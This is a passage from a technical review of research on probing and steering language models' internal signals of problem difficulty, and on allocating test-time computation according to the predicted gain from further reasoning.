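| Qwen 7B, science | 1,022 / 6,998 / 8,380 | 5.7 / 33.9 / 40.3 |
| Qwen 14B, science | 886 / 6,366 / 5,137 | 15.4 / 50.8 / 50.2 |
| Qwen 32B, science | 266 / 5,881 / 7,274 | 17.4 / 55.8 / 54.3 |
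| QwQ-32B, science | 6,490 / 8,088 / 9,863 | 48.4 / 60.6 / 55.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, code | 1,972 / 4,682 / 10,482 | 26.3 / 8.7 / 0.8 |
| Qwen 7B, code | 281 / 1,626 / 4,688 | 61.9 / 79.2 / 80.9 |
| Qwen 32B, code | 231 / 1,202 / 3,466 | 52.1 / 79.5 / 86.0 |

Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning in every row. Adding it lengthened the reasoning in every row except the 14-billion-parameter model on science, where it also shortened the reasoning. Subtracting usually lowered accuracy, but shorter reasoning may not be the only cause. Guessing on the four-option science questions would get about 25% right, and three of the models scored well below that at λ = −0.2, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer.

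The smallest model did better on code when it wrote less. Sheng and colleagues explain that its long responses tend to stray from the instructions or get cut off at the token limit.

On easy questions, from level 1 of MATH and a set of 100 from MMLU, subtracting the vector also greatly reduced reasoning tokens without harming accuracy. This resembles Harding's correction experiment, since the model may have been treating these questions as harder than they are. But Sheng and colleagues do not show that the signal was too high on them. If the model habitually checks easy answers too many times, any intervention that made it stop sooner would also have little effect on accuracy.

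### The end-of-thinking marker

A reasoning model stops thinking when it generates a special marker. Like every possible next token, the marker has a logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. Sheng and colleagues found that adding their vector lowered the marker's logit and subtracting it raised the logit. The marker's logit changed much more than the logits of randomly chosen tokens or of the token that ends the whole response. Adding or subtracting the vector left the length of the final answer, which follows the marker, largely unchanged.

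Small changes to this logit can have large effects because the model could stop at any token. Suppose a model ends its reasoning with probability 1/2,000 at each token, and so writes 2,000 tokens on average. Lowering the marker's logit by 0.5 divides the odds of stopping by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises the average length to about 3,300 tokens. Real models are much more likely to stop at some points than at others, but a vector could lengthen their reasoning in the same way without affecting anything else about it.

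Sheng and colleagues argue that their vector does more than this. Instead of steering, they multiplied the marker's logit by a constant. Multiplying by 0.8 reduced accuracy to almost zero in all five models, which usually kept reasoning until they reached or nearly reached the token limit. Doubling the logit had little effect on four models. In the fifth, it shortened the reasoning but produced very long final answers, and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. They conclude that changes in the logit result from planning and do not cause it.

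But multiplication is a poor control. If the logit is 30 at a natural stopping point, multiplying it by 0.8 lowers it by 6 and divides the odds of stopping by about 400, but where the logit is close to zero, it changes almost nothing. A fairer control would subtract a constant from the logit, chosen to match the average effect of steering. If this lengthened the reasoning and changed accuracy by the same amounts as steering did, a lower probability of stopping would be enough to explain the results.

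They also report that positive steering makes words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" more likely. Most of these changes are tiny, and the figure for "Wait" moves by less than one ten-millionth. Only "Alright" changes much, falling by 0.20 when λ is −0.2. "Alright" is one of the openings that Liu and colleagues linked to longer chains of thought, so part of the vector's effect could come from the choice of first word.

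### Steering a small mathematics model

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the weights of a probe for human-rated difficulty and tested it on 500 MATH problems. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, with the largest gains at the strongest setting. It also made the outputs shorter, and they contained more Python code. Steering towards "hard" made the outputs longer and lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except that the mildest setting raised accuracy on hard ones.

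Steering in the harder direction usually lengthens the output both in this study and in that of Sheng and colleagues, but in this study the extra text is often useless. One problem was to find how many positive numbers can have a sum of 96, a sum of squares of 144 and a sum of cubes of 216. (The answer is 64, because the numbers must all equal 1.5.) The model repeated a meaningless word fragment until it reached the length limit when steered towards "hard", but wrote a short solution with code and got the right answer when steered towards "easy".

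The model also produced the meaningless repetition on this problem without any steering, so part of the gain from steering towards "easy" may come from preventing this existing fault. The extra code may also contribute, since running a calculation in code, or even just writing it out, can help with mathematics. Easy problems in the training data may come with short solutions or code more often, in which case the direction would represent a style of answer as well as difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell do not compare the difficulty direction with random directions or with a direction for code, and they acknowledge that the effects may be specific to this model.

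### Rescaling attention heads

Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Lee and colleagues looked for heads in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that contribute to their difficulty probe's score. They kept one head's output at a time, set the others to zero, and measured how much the score differed between problems at difficulty levels 9 and 3. Four heads seemed to respond to easy problems and four others to hard ones.

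They multiplied the outputs of the "easy" heads by 0.1 and those of the "hard" heads by 2 to make problems register as harder. The probe's average prediction for level 3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8. This rise was almost guaranteed, because they had used the same probe to choose the heads, and the heads feed directly into the activation that the probe reads.

The change in output length is more informative. The average fell from 809 to 692 tokens at level 3 and by 3% to 15% at the other four levels tested. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model stops early on problems that seem hard.

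They then repeated the intervention with a new probe, trained on problems they had not used to choose the heads. The table shows how much the probe's difficulty predictions changed when they rescaled the selected heads, heads with outputs of similar size, or random heads.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards easier, selected heads | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
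| Towards easier, similar size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Towards easier, random heads | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Towards harder, selected heads | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Towards harder, similar size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| Towards harder, random heads | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

In Qwen, the model used in the original experiment, rescaling random heads lowered predicted difficulty almost three times as much as rescaling the selected heads. The intervention meant to make problems seem harder also slightly lowered predicted difficulty. These results are evidence against the claim that the selected heads encode difficulty in Qwen. In the other two models, the selected heads did better at making problems seem easier. For making problems seem harder, heads of similar size had more than twice the effect of the selected heads in the DeepSeek model, and the selected heads had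 almost no effect in Llama.

The changes in length do not follow the changes in predicted difficulty either. In Llama, the "harder" intervention lengthened the output by 267 tokens, although the new probe's prediction changed by only 0.003 on a scale from 3 to 9. In Qwen, the "easier" intervention shortened the output by 108 tokens, but the original experiment had found that the "harder" intervention shortened it too. Compared with rescaling heads of similar size, however, the "harder" intervention made Qwen's output 36 tokens longer. Several of these differences are statistically significant, so the heads probably do affect length. But if the new probe measures difficulty correctly, the effect cannot come mainly from a change in the model's representation of difficulty.

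### A signal that probes can read but steering barely changes

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger steering test on a related signal, how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. The model ignored the error, openly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. It followed the error in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BBH. Its ordinary accuracy on these datasets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so its answers depended more on the written reasoning in the datasets that were harder for it.

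They fitted probes to activations around the inserted error to predict which of the three outcomes would follow. At first they labelled the outcomes with a simple rule based partly on words such as "wait" and "actually", and a probe matched 99.9% of the labels. But on MMLU, the inserted errors sometimes contained such words, and the rule counted those errors as corrections. The labels therefore depended partly on the kind of error inserted, which a probe could easily detect. After a language model had relabelled the cases, the same kind of probe on the same activations was only 75.0% accurate, compared with about 67% for always predicting the most common outcome. Difficulty labels carry the same risk if they partly reflect which contest a problem comes from, because a probe could match them by detecting the contest.

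Jia and Mu then steered the model along the direction that predicted whether it would follow the error. Steering had no consistent effect across 11,556 generations, which included tests at nine layers and with random directions. In the main test, the model still answered correctly in all 726 runs on cases where it had originally ignored the error, and still answered incorrectly in 682 of 726 runs on cases where it had originally followed it. An apparent effect in the average over all cases arose only because the tests contained different mixtures of cases.

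Steering with a combination of eight directions did somewhat better. At the strongest setting, the outcome changed in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the error (24.6%, 95% interval 15% to 37%). This result was the best from 66 combinations of settings, so it probably overstates the effect. Cases where the model had ignored the error still hardly changed.

The experiment shows that a direction can predict behaviour without giving much control over it. The model might still use the information in that direction. In the single-direction tests, the added vector had a length of at most 10, while Ferrando and colleagues changed the behaviour of a smaller Gemma model with vectors about twice as long as the activation. If the activations here are much longer than 10, the steering may have been too weak.

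### Why the results disagree

Differences between the models explain some of the conflict. Sheng and colleagues steered models that had learned to write long chains of thought and end them with a marker, so a vector that acts on the marker can control the length of the chain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B have no such marker. Training can also change what individual heads do. Lee and colleagues found that the four "easy" heads from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded more to hard problems in the distilled DeepSeek model.

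But Gjølbye and colleagues found no effect when they steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models that Sheng and colleagues had steered. They added a difficulty direction to its activations while it reasoned about programming problems, with shifts of up to three standard deviations of the natural variation along that direction. The average length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens whether they used the difficulty direction, a random direction or one at right angles to the difficulty direction. For the same model, Sheng and colleagues changed the average length on programming problems from 1,905 tokens at λ = −0.2 to 10,233 at λ = 0.2.

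A likely reason is that Gjølbye and colleagues fitted their direction after removing the part of the activations and of the difficulty labels that reasoning length linearly predicts. The vectors that Sheng and colleagues used could contain both difficulty and a tendency to keep writing. Suppose activations have two entries, the first for difficulty and the second for the tendency to keep writing, and harder problems are higher by (4, 3) on average. Suppose also that the model doesn't use the first entry. Adding (4, 3) would still lengthen the reasoning, because it raises the second entry. A direction fitted after removing the effect of length would be close to (1, 0), and adding it would change nothing.

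*DyCon* (2026) provides independent evidence that difficulty and remaining length overlap. It used reasoning length as a stand-in for difficulty and found that activations from points where the model had little left to write largely coincided with those for easy problems. Gjølbye and colleagues' null result has other possible explanations, however. They steered at a single layer, and their probe measured difficulty for language models, not people. On programming problems, the probe accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in difficulty. Testing both kinds of vector on the same model, problems and layers would show whether removing length explains the difference in results.

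They also erased up to six directions that predicted difficulty, after which linear probes could recover almost no information about difficulty. The relationship between difficulty and the directness of the path of activations did not change. This is weak evidence about whether the model uses difficulty, because they erased the directions from recorded activations after the model had finished. Each activation also has 3,584 entries, so removing a few directions will barely change the distances that determine directness.

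Steering can also push activations outside the range in which the model works normally. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered along directions associated with the end of the reasoning. Reasoning length changed fairly smoothly at strengths up to 0.8, and accuracy changed by only about 1% at strengths up to 0.4. Beyond 0.8, the model fell into loops, and its output grew longer without progress. Leaving the normal range could explain the repetition in the small mathematics model and the below-chance scores on science questions, but it probably doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's outputs were moderately shorter than normal.

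Researchers could check for this problem by moving activations only as far as they naturally differ between difficulty levels. For example, they could shift a level 2 problem's activations to the average for level 4 and compare the resulting reasoning with what the model normally writes for level 4 problems. If the signal controls reasoning in the usual way, the two should be similar in length and in how often the model tries new methods or checks its work.

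### Control of length and the value of continuing

There is good evidence that steering can control reasoning length, at least in distilled reasoning models and QwQ. The effect is large, appears on several kinds of task, and plausibly works through the end-of-thinking marker. It is less clear that difficulty controls length, because steering along other directions changes it too. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) added a direction associated with confidence after the model proposed an answer, and responses became 8.4% to 20.0% shorter. The models tended to repeat their answer or state it more confidently. Accuracy fell on harder datasets when steering could begin at the first proposed answer, so the paper also tested waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens.

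None of these experiments shows that models weigh the gain from further reasoning against the computation it takes. On code execution, adding the difficulty vector at λ = 0.15 made the 32-billion-parameter distilled model write 2.4 times as much, and its accuracy rose from 79.5% to 93.6%. The same strength made QwQ-32B write 1.5 times as much, although it was already right 99.1% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 98.6%. The vector could lengthen the output by inflating an estimate of how much further reasoning would help, or simply by making the model less likely to stop, and the change in length is consistent with both.

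The signal's strength before any steering is better evidence of whether it represents difficulty or the value of further computation. On problems that are too hard for the model, an estimate of value should be low, while a difficulty signal would be at its highest. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length makes a difference mainly on questions the model solves some of the time, and very little on the hardest ones.

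## Predicting the gain from more computation

Directly testing whether a model represents the value of further computation requires labels that record how much extra computation improved the answer. Few studies have collected such labels. Most systems that divide computation among questions predict the chance of success, then use a formula outside the model to calculate the gain.

### Dividing a budget of samples

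Damani and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in 2024. They considered n questions and an average budget of B samples per question, and chose the numbers of samples b₁, …, bₙ to maximise

Σ q(xᵢ, bᵢ), subject to Σ bᵢ ≤ B·n

where q(x, b) is the expected reward on question x with b samples. A greedy procedure solves this problem. It gives the next sample to the question with the largest predicted gain from one more, and repeats this until the budget runs out. The result is optimal if each sample on a question adds less than the one before, which is true when a checker recognises correct answers.

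Suppose a model has success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three questions. With a budget of five samples, the greedy procedure gives them one, three and one. With 20 samples, it gives them two, five and 13. The hardest question gets most of the larger budget because its gains from each extra sample shrink slowly, while the other two soon almost certainly have a correct answer. Damani and colleagues found the same shift from easier to harder questions as they raised the budget.

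The table shows what their predictors learned in each experiment.

| Task | Label | Computation saved at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | success rate | 25% to 50%, at 8 or more samples per question |
| Code | success rate | mixed results at 8 or more samples |
| Chat | gain from each extra sample | 0% to 10% |
| Choosing a weak or strong procedure | chance that the strong procedure's response is preferred | 25% to 50% of calls to the strong procedure |

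In mathematics and code, the predictor output only a success rate p, and Damani and colleagues calculated the gains from p using the formula for repeated sampling, so the network did not have to represent a gain. For mathematics, they fine-tuned the language model itself, using a method that adds a small number of trainable parameters, so the training may have created the information the predictor used. For code, they left the model unchanged and trained a small neural network on its last activation before the answer.

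On code, a small error in the predicted success rate can badly distort the predicted gain. The model failed all 100 attempts on half of the programming problems, compared with 5% of the mathematics problems. If the predictor gives one of these unsolved programming problems a success rate of 1%, the formula gives a gain of 0.01 for the first attempt, and the gain falls by only 1% with each further attempt. On a problem that the model solves half the time, the seventh attempt adds 0.0078. The greedy procedure would therefore make 25 attempts on the unsolved problem before making a seventh attempt on the other one.

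At large budgets, this version did worse than giving every problem the same number of samples. Another version sorted problems into bins by predicted success and gave every problem in a bin the same budget. It did better than equal allocation at every total budget, probably because the lowest bin mixed problems the model couldn't solve with ones it was unlikely to solve, and so had a low average gain. Predicting 1% instead of 0% would hardly affect AUROC, but it determined where much of the budget went.

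### Predictors trained on the gain itself

Chat is a better test of whether the gain is predictable, because a prompt's average score doesn't determine the gain the way a success rate does. A separate network, called a reward model, scores each response, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a second sample raises the expected best score by 0.56s, whatever the average score. More samples therefore help a lot when the responses to a prompt vary in quality, but not when they are uniformly poor.

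Damani and colleagues trained a small network on a chat model's activations to predict these gains. On ordinary user prompts, using its predictions saved at most 10% of the samples, whereas perfect knowledge of the gains would have saved 15% to 25%. The savings rose to 25% to 40% on a test set that contained only the prompts whose scores varied the most or the least. The activations are therefore useful for identifying extreme cases but less useful for the prompts in between, which make up most real traffic.

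The experiments on choosing between procedures also used a label close to gain, the probability that the strong procedure would produce the better response. In one experiment, the weak procedure was a model with 2 billion parameters and the strong one a related model with 7 billion. In the other, the strong procedure used a second network to guide the choice of each token, which took about ten times as much computation. In both experiments, the predictors closed about a third of the gap between the loss of a constant forecast and the lowest possible loss, compared with 66% when predicting success on code and 60% when predicting success in mathematics. Gain seems harder to predict than success, though the tasks and models also differ.

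The paper compares its predictors only with a constant forecast, not with a text-only baseline, so none of these results shows that the activations contain information beyond what can be read from the prompt. For example, requests for a poem might have more varied scores than requests for a definition, and a reader could tell the two apart from the prompts alone.

### Asking whether a fresh start would be better

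Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict whether it would improve on a response by starting over. After the model wrote a response, they appended the question "Would you do better if you started over?" and measured the probability it assigned to "No". To create the training labels, they had the model write two responses to each prompt and scored both with a reward model. They labeled a response "Yes" if it lost and "No" if it won or tied. About 40% of the pairs were ties.

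This label depends on both how good the response is and how well the model can do on the prompt. Suppose a response to a hard prompt scores 0.3 and the model's other attempts never score higher, while a response to another prompt scores 0.6 and other attempts often reach 0.9. A rule that resamples low-scoring responses would choose the hard prompt, where resampling wouldn't improve the score. Manvi and colleagues tested such a rule on GSM8K, using scores from the reward model that had supplied their labels. It did little better than resampling at random.

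With the trained predictions, the model reached 89.2% on GSM8K using an average of 1.2 samples per problem, and 90.8% using an average of 3.7. It scored 84.2% with one random sample and 91.0% with the best of 16. Part of the improvement at 1.2 samples may come from how the procedure generates its first response rather than from the predictions. It always takes the most likely token, which can be more accurate than random sampling.

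The model also learned to make this judgement partway through a response. For each request in a set of general user requests, Manvi and colleagues started 16 responses and stopped the 12 least promising after 128 tokens. This cut the number of tokens generated by 56%, while the share of responses preferred to GPT-4's fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%.

These predictions are closer to an estimate of gain than a success probe is, but they don't capture the full value of computation. They give the probability that a new response would be better but not how much better it would be, and the resources it would use are taken into account only through a threshold that the experimenter sets.

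These results also show what the model can learn, not what it represented beforehand. The only evidence about the model before fine-tuning comes from asking it the same question and using its answers to choose among 16 finished responses. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.5 points, compared with 6.8 points after fine-tuning. Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt requires ranking them, which is a weaker ability than judging whether another response is worth generating.

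Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, separated the estimates from the decision. Their system, ZIP-RC, trains a model to predict a joint distribution over the quality of its final answer and the number of tokens it has left to write. The model makes this prediction at every token, using output entries that it doesn't need for text. A formula then computes the expected quality of the best answer in a set of samples and subtracts penalties for total computation and waiting time.

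The joint distribution matters because a confidence score alone can mislead. An attempt with a 30% chance of success may be worth finishing if it needs 100 more tokens, but not if it needs 20,000. On mathematics problems, ZIP-RC improved accuracy by up to 12% over majority voting while using the same amount of computation or less on average. The trained model predicts only reward and length, and a separate formula uses those predictions to calculate the value of further computation.

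### A reward based on the value of computation

De Sabbata and colleagues put the value of computation into the training itself. Their reward for a chain of thought z, on question x with correct answer y, is

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ·l(z)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer, l(z) is the length of the chain in tokens, and γ sets the price of a token. The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability of the correct answer.

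Because the reward is logarithmic, it differs from the improvement in accuracy. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 gives the same reward as raising it from 0.1 to 1, although the first change adds 0.009 to expected accuracy and the second adds 0.9.

The training procedure further weakens the link to the value of computation. De Sabbata and colleagues had the model write four chains for each question, then fine-tuned it on those with rewards above the average of the four. But log π(y | x) is the same for all four chains, so it cancels when each reward is compared with the average. The selection therefore compares longer and shorter chains only with one another, not with answering immediately. This can still teach a model to reason briefly where extra steps don't help, because the shortest chain then has the highest reward.

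The comparison method, STaR, fine-tuned the same models on any chain that led to a correct answer. Relative to STaR, the new reward cut the average output of Llama 3.1 8B by 32%, to 146 tokens, and that of Llama 3.2 3B by 23%, to 171 tokens. Average accuracy was slightly higher for both models.

A model that had learned to write less on every question would also produce shorter chains. To check for this, De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning, and hard otherwise. Under the new reward, the smaller model's chains were 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. For the larger model, the figures were 36.0% and 35.9%, so the new reward shortened its chains but didn't adapt their length to difficulty any more than STaR did.

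This split measures difficulty rather than gain, since the hard questions include some that reasoning can solve and some that it can't. A comparison of subjects on a multiple-choice exam outside the training data is more informative. The smaller model shortened its reasoning most on subjects that mainly require recall, and less on subjects such as physics and engineering, which often require several steps. Either an estimate of the value of further reasoning or a rule that links subjects to lengths would produce this pattern, and the study does not examine the model's activations.

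### Choosing between models with success probes

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their success probes to decide which model should answer a question. They fitted a separate probe for each of five options: a Qwen mathematics model, a distilled DeepSeek model, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For each question, the router chooses the option i with the highest value of

p̂ᵢ − λĉᵢ

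where p̂ᵢ is the predicted chance of success, ĉᵢ is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of cost against accuracy.

For example, suppose a cheap model has a predicted success rate of 0.70 and a cost of 0.1, while an expensive one has 0.90 and 1.0. With λ = 0.2, they score 0.68 and 0.70, so the router picks the expensive model. If the cheap model's predicted success rate rises to 0.75, its score becomes 0.73 and the router picks it instead. The router is comparing the predicted gain from the expensive model with the extra cost multiplied by λ, which is 0.18 here. It therefore approximates the value of computation, but it uses success estimates from two different models and a cost that neither model represents.

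The table shows the results on 5,000 MATH problems, with five attempts per problem and a majority vote.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router using text embeddings | 92.0% | $38.60 |
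| Perfect knowledge of who succeeds | 95.7% | $6.37 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that their router saves about 70% compared with using high effort on every problem. Most of that saving requires no probe, because using medium effort on every problem is 71% cheaper than high effort and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. Compared with medium effort, the router at λ = 0.2 saves 12% and gains 0.3 points.

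Random assignment is another way to isolate the probes' contribution. Sending a random 82% of the problems to medium effort and the rest to low effort would also cost $10.35, with about 90.5% accuracy. The probes therefore add about 1.2 points at the same cost. That is a real benefit on 5,000 problems, but much smaller than readers might infer from the headline figure. The embedding router sent 94% of problems to high effort, so its high cost is weak evidence about whether text could support better routing. A word-count router trained on the same outcomes would be a fairer comparison.

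The result on the 2025 AIME is weaker. The router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort, and the paper reports a cost saving of 37%, although its dollar figures ($1.15 against $1.75) give 34%. The router sent 16 of the 30 problems to high effort, 13 to medium effort and one to the DeepSeek model. It solved 28, while random assignment in the same proportions would solve 26.3 on average. Accuracy also depends heavily on the weight λ, falling from 93.3% at λ = 0.04 to 86.7% at λ = 0.08.

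On GSM8K there was little to gain from routing. The Qwen mathematics model alone scored 94.5% for $0.43, and the router reached the same accuracy for $0.47.

The probes for GPT-OSS-20B come close to a test for gain, because they predict the same model's success at different levels of effort. The predicted success rate at high effort minus the rate at low effort predicts how much the extra reasoning adds. The paper doesn't report how well this difference matches the measured gain, and the match could be poor even if both probes are fairly good. On MATH, moving from low to high effort adds 5.4 points on average. If each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

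### More samples for harder questions

In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used human-rated difficulty to allocate computation. They trained a linear probe on the outputs of individual units in the model's feed-forward networks to separate problems from the easiest and hardest levels of MATH. If a new problem's probe score is below the average for its dataset, the model answers once. Otherwise it keeps sampling until more than half of its answers agree, up to 40 answers.

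On 500 MATH problems, this took 76% to 87% fewer samples than always taking 40, with similar or higher accuracy. It also used fewer samples than three other adaptive methods, but those methods stop only when 95% of all answers, or all five of the latest answers, agree. The probe method's looser stopping rule could explain much of the saving, and Yoon and colleagues do not test the same rule without the probe.

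The results on harder problems show how difficulty differs from the value of further computation. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B used an average of 26 samples per problem and scored 13.3%. When a model rarely finds the right answer, its wrong answers are often scattered, so the rule keeps sampling even though a majority vote is unlikely to be correct. Setting the threshold at the dataset's average also means that problems with below-average scores get only one sample, even if every problem in the set would benefit from more.

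### The missing probe for the gain from thinking

Many reasoning models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so researchers could label each question with the model's accuracy with a chain of thought minus its accuracy without one. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a probe to predict this difference.

*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models with and without thinking on tasks that involve manipulating individual characters. Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate without thinking when the prompt contained one example, and thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's accuracy on four tasks that it had nearly mastered. These comparisons cover whole tasks, but training a probe requires a label for each question.

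Li and Bai (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, report that linear probes can decode several states from reasoning models' activations, including the model's assessment of its own capability and how much effort it is allocating. Effort is related to the gain from more computation but doesn't measure it, because a model can put a lot of effort into a question where thinking achieves nothing.

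*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compares probes on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations, a control that any probe for gain should include. It used activations from before the answer to predict how accurate a model would be under various image conditions. For one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, the probe found information specific to its weaknesses, with a partial correlation of 0.44. Probes on two other models' activations predicted the same weaknesses with correlations of 0.35 and 0.33. The probe on GLM-4.6V-Flash's own activations beat the better of these by 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.28. If a probe for gain worked equally well on another model's activations, it would be detecting something about the question.

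### Whether models have a reason to represent value

The systems described above allocate computation usefully without any sign of a value estimate inside the model. A success estimate and a formula were enough to save up to half the samples in mathematics. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) used fixed prompts, with no trained predictor, to have a model choose its tools and search method. An outside model scored each reasoning step so that the system could drop weak attempts. On 500 MATH problems, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.8% to 65.4%. The prompted choices might draw on some internal estimate of value, but the scores that guided the search came from the outside model.

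Ordinary training also gives models little reason to compare how much work different questions deserve, because they usually see one question at a time. When Fan and colleagues set exams in which all the questions shared a token budget, harder questions received more tokens, but the correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 with five questions to 0.11 with 20. They interpret this as a reaction to difficulty, in which models that have started a hard question keep working on it while tokens last. Planning in advance should have made allocation more selective as the budget tightened, but the models largely worked through the questions in order, and the share of questions on which the open-weight models did substantial work fell from 80% to 40%.

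A model may learn to estimate the value of further computation if its training rewards correct answers and penalises length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the penalty is 0.0001 per token, and the model can spend 2,000 tokens on reasoning. On the six-digit multiplication, reasoning raises the chance of success from 0.2 to almost 1, so it adds about 0.6 to the expected reward after the penalty. On the painter's birth year, reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, so the penalty lowers the expected reward by 0.2. A model that could predict this gain or loss would earn more reward than one that could predict only its chance of success, so training should favour internal features that help predict it.

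Recent training methods create this pressure directly. *When2Think* (2026) trains a model to decide whether to reason within its thinking block or to close the block immediately and answer. The probability that such a model assigns to the end-of-thinking marker at the first step is a natural place to look for a comparison of gain and cost. Outside language, *DeepJEPA* shows that a network can learn a useful approximation of the gain from more computation. Its component for deciding on further updates was trained with measured reductions in error as labels, and it triggered extra computation mainly when a simulated robot was touching objects, where small errors can change the best action. A language model would not have these labels and would have to learn the gain from rewards.

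The same pressure could instead teach a model simpler rules based on the type of question, such as reasoning through arithmetic but answering questions about birth years immediately. The model would earn nearly the same reward without estimating the gain from more computation. These rules would fail when the penalty for using tokens changed or an unfamiliar type of question appeared, so those are the conditions to test.

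### An experiment with matched success rates

A decisive experiment would compare questions that a model answers correctly equally often with little computation but that benefit differently from more. The questions would need to include calculation, logic and factual recall, and each would be tested at several token budgets. *When More Thinking Hurts* enforces such budgets by adding the word "Wait" when the model would stop early and inserting the end-of-thinking marker when the budget runs out. In that paper, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model at first rose by 3.2% per 500 tokens, then fell beyond 12,000 tokens. The paper used deterministic generation, so each problem was either right or wrong at each budget. Measuring the gain on a single question requires many random attempts.

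Researchers would then group questions by success rate at the smallest budget and test whether activations predict the gain within each group. Noise in the success rates can make a difficulty probe look like a value probe. Suppose one question has true success rates of 0.1 with the small budget and 0.4 with the large one, and another has 0.3 and 0.6. Both gain 0.3. If the model happened to succeed in 20% of a few small-budget attempts at each question, the two would be grouped together, with apparent gains of 0.2 and 0.4. A probe that detected only the true success rate would then seem to predict which question gains more. Researchers can remove this bias by using one set of attempts to group the questions and a fresh set to calculate the gain. The fresh small-budget attempts would average 0.1 and 0.3, so both estimated gains would average 0.3.

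The probe's predictions would have to be more accurate than those from a smooth curve fitted to the success rate and from a strong language model that is given the question and trained on the same gains. They should also be more accurate than those from a probe on another model's activations. Testing the probe on types of question left out of training would show whether it had learned more than which subjects benefit from reasoning.

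A next step would be to state the token budget in the prompt and vary it. A probe could easily detect the number itself, so the important result is how the predicted gain depends on the budget and the question together. Raising the limit from 200 to 4,000 tokens should increase the predicted gain for the multiplication problem but not for the painter question, even at budgets the probe wasn't trained on.

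Researchers can distinguish an estimate of gain from an estimate of net value by varying the penalty for using tokens. Suppose a question is worth 10 points and 2,000 more tokens would raise the chance of success by 0.3, adding 3 points to the expected score. If the penalty is 1 point per 1,000 tokens, the model would lose 2 points and should continue. If the penalty is 2 points per 1,000 tokens, it would lose 4 points and should stop. An estimate of gain should be the same in both cases, while an estimate of net value should change from positive to negative. If a direction in the activations followed this pattern, researchers could steer along it and check whether the model shifted computation to the questions that benefit most.

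A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent the gain nonlinearly, or only after it has begun to reason and its first approach has worked or failed. Fitting the same probes a few hundred tokens into the reasoning would test the second possibility. The text-only baseline would then be a reader's prediction of the gain, based on the partial reasoning.

The test would be affordable. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 within the matched groups would take about 800 questions. With 1,000 questions, two budgets, 100 attempts at each and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, the model would generate 800 million tokens. At the price Lugoloobi and colleagues used for GPT-OSS-20B, $0.30 per million output tokens, they would cost $240.
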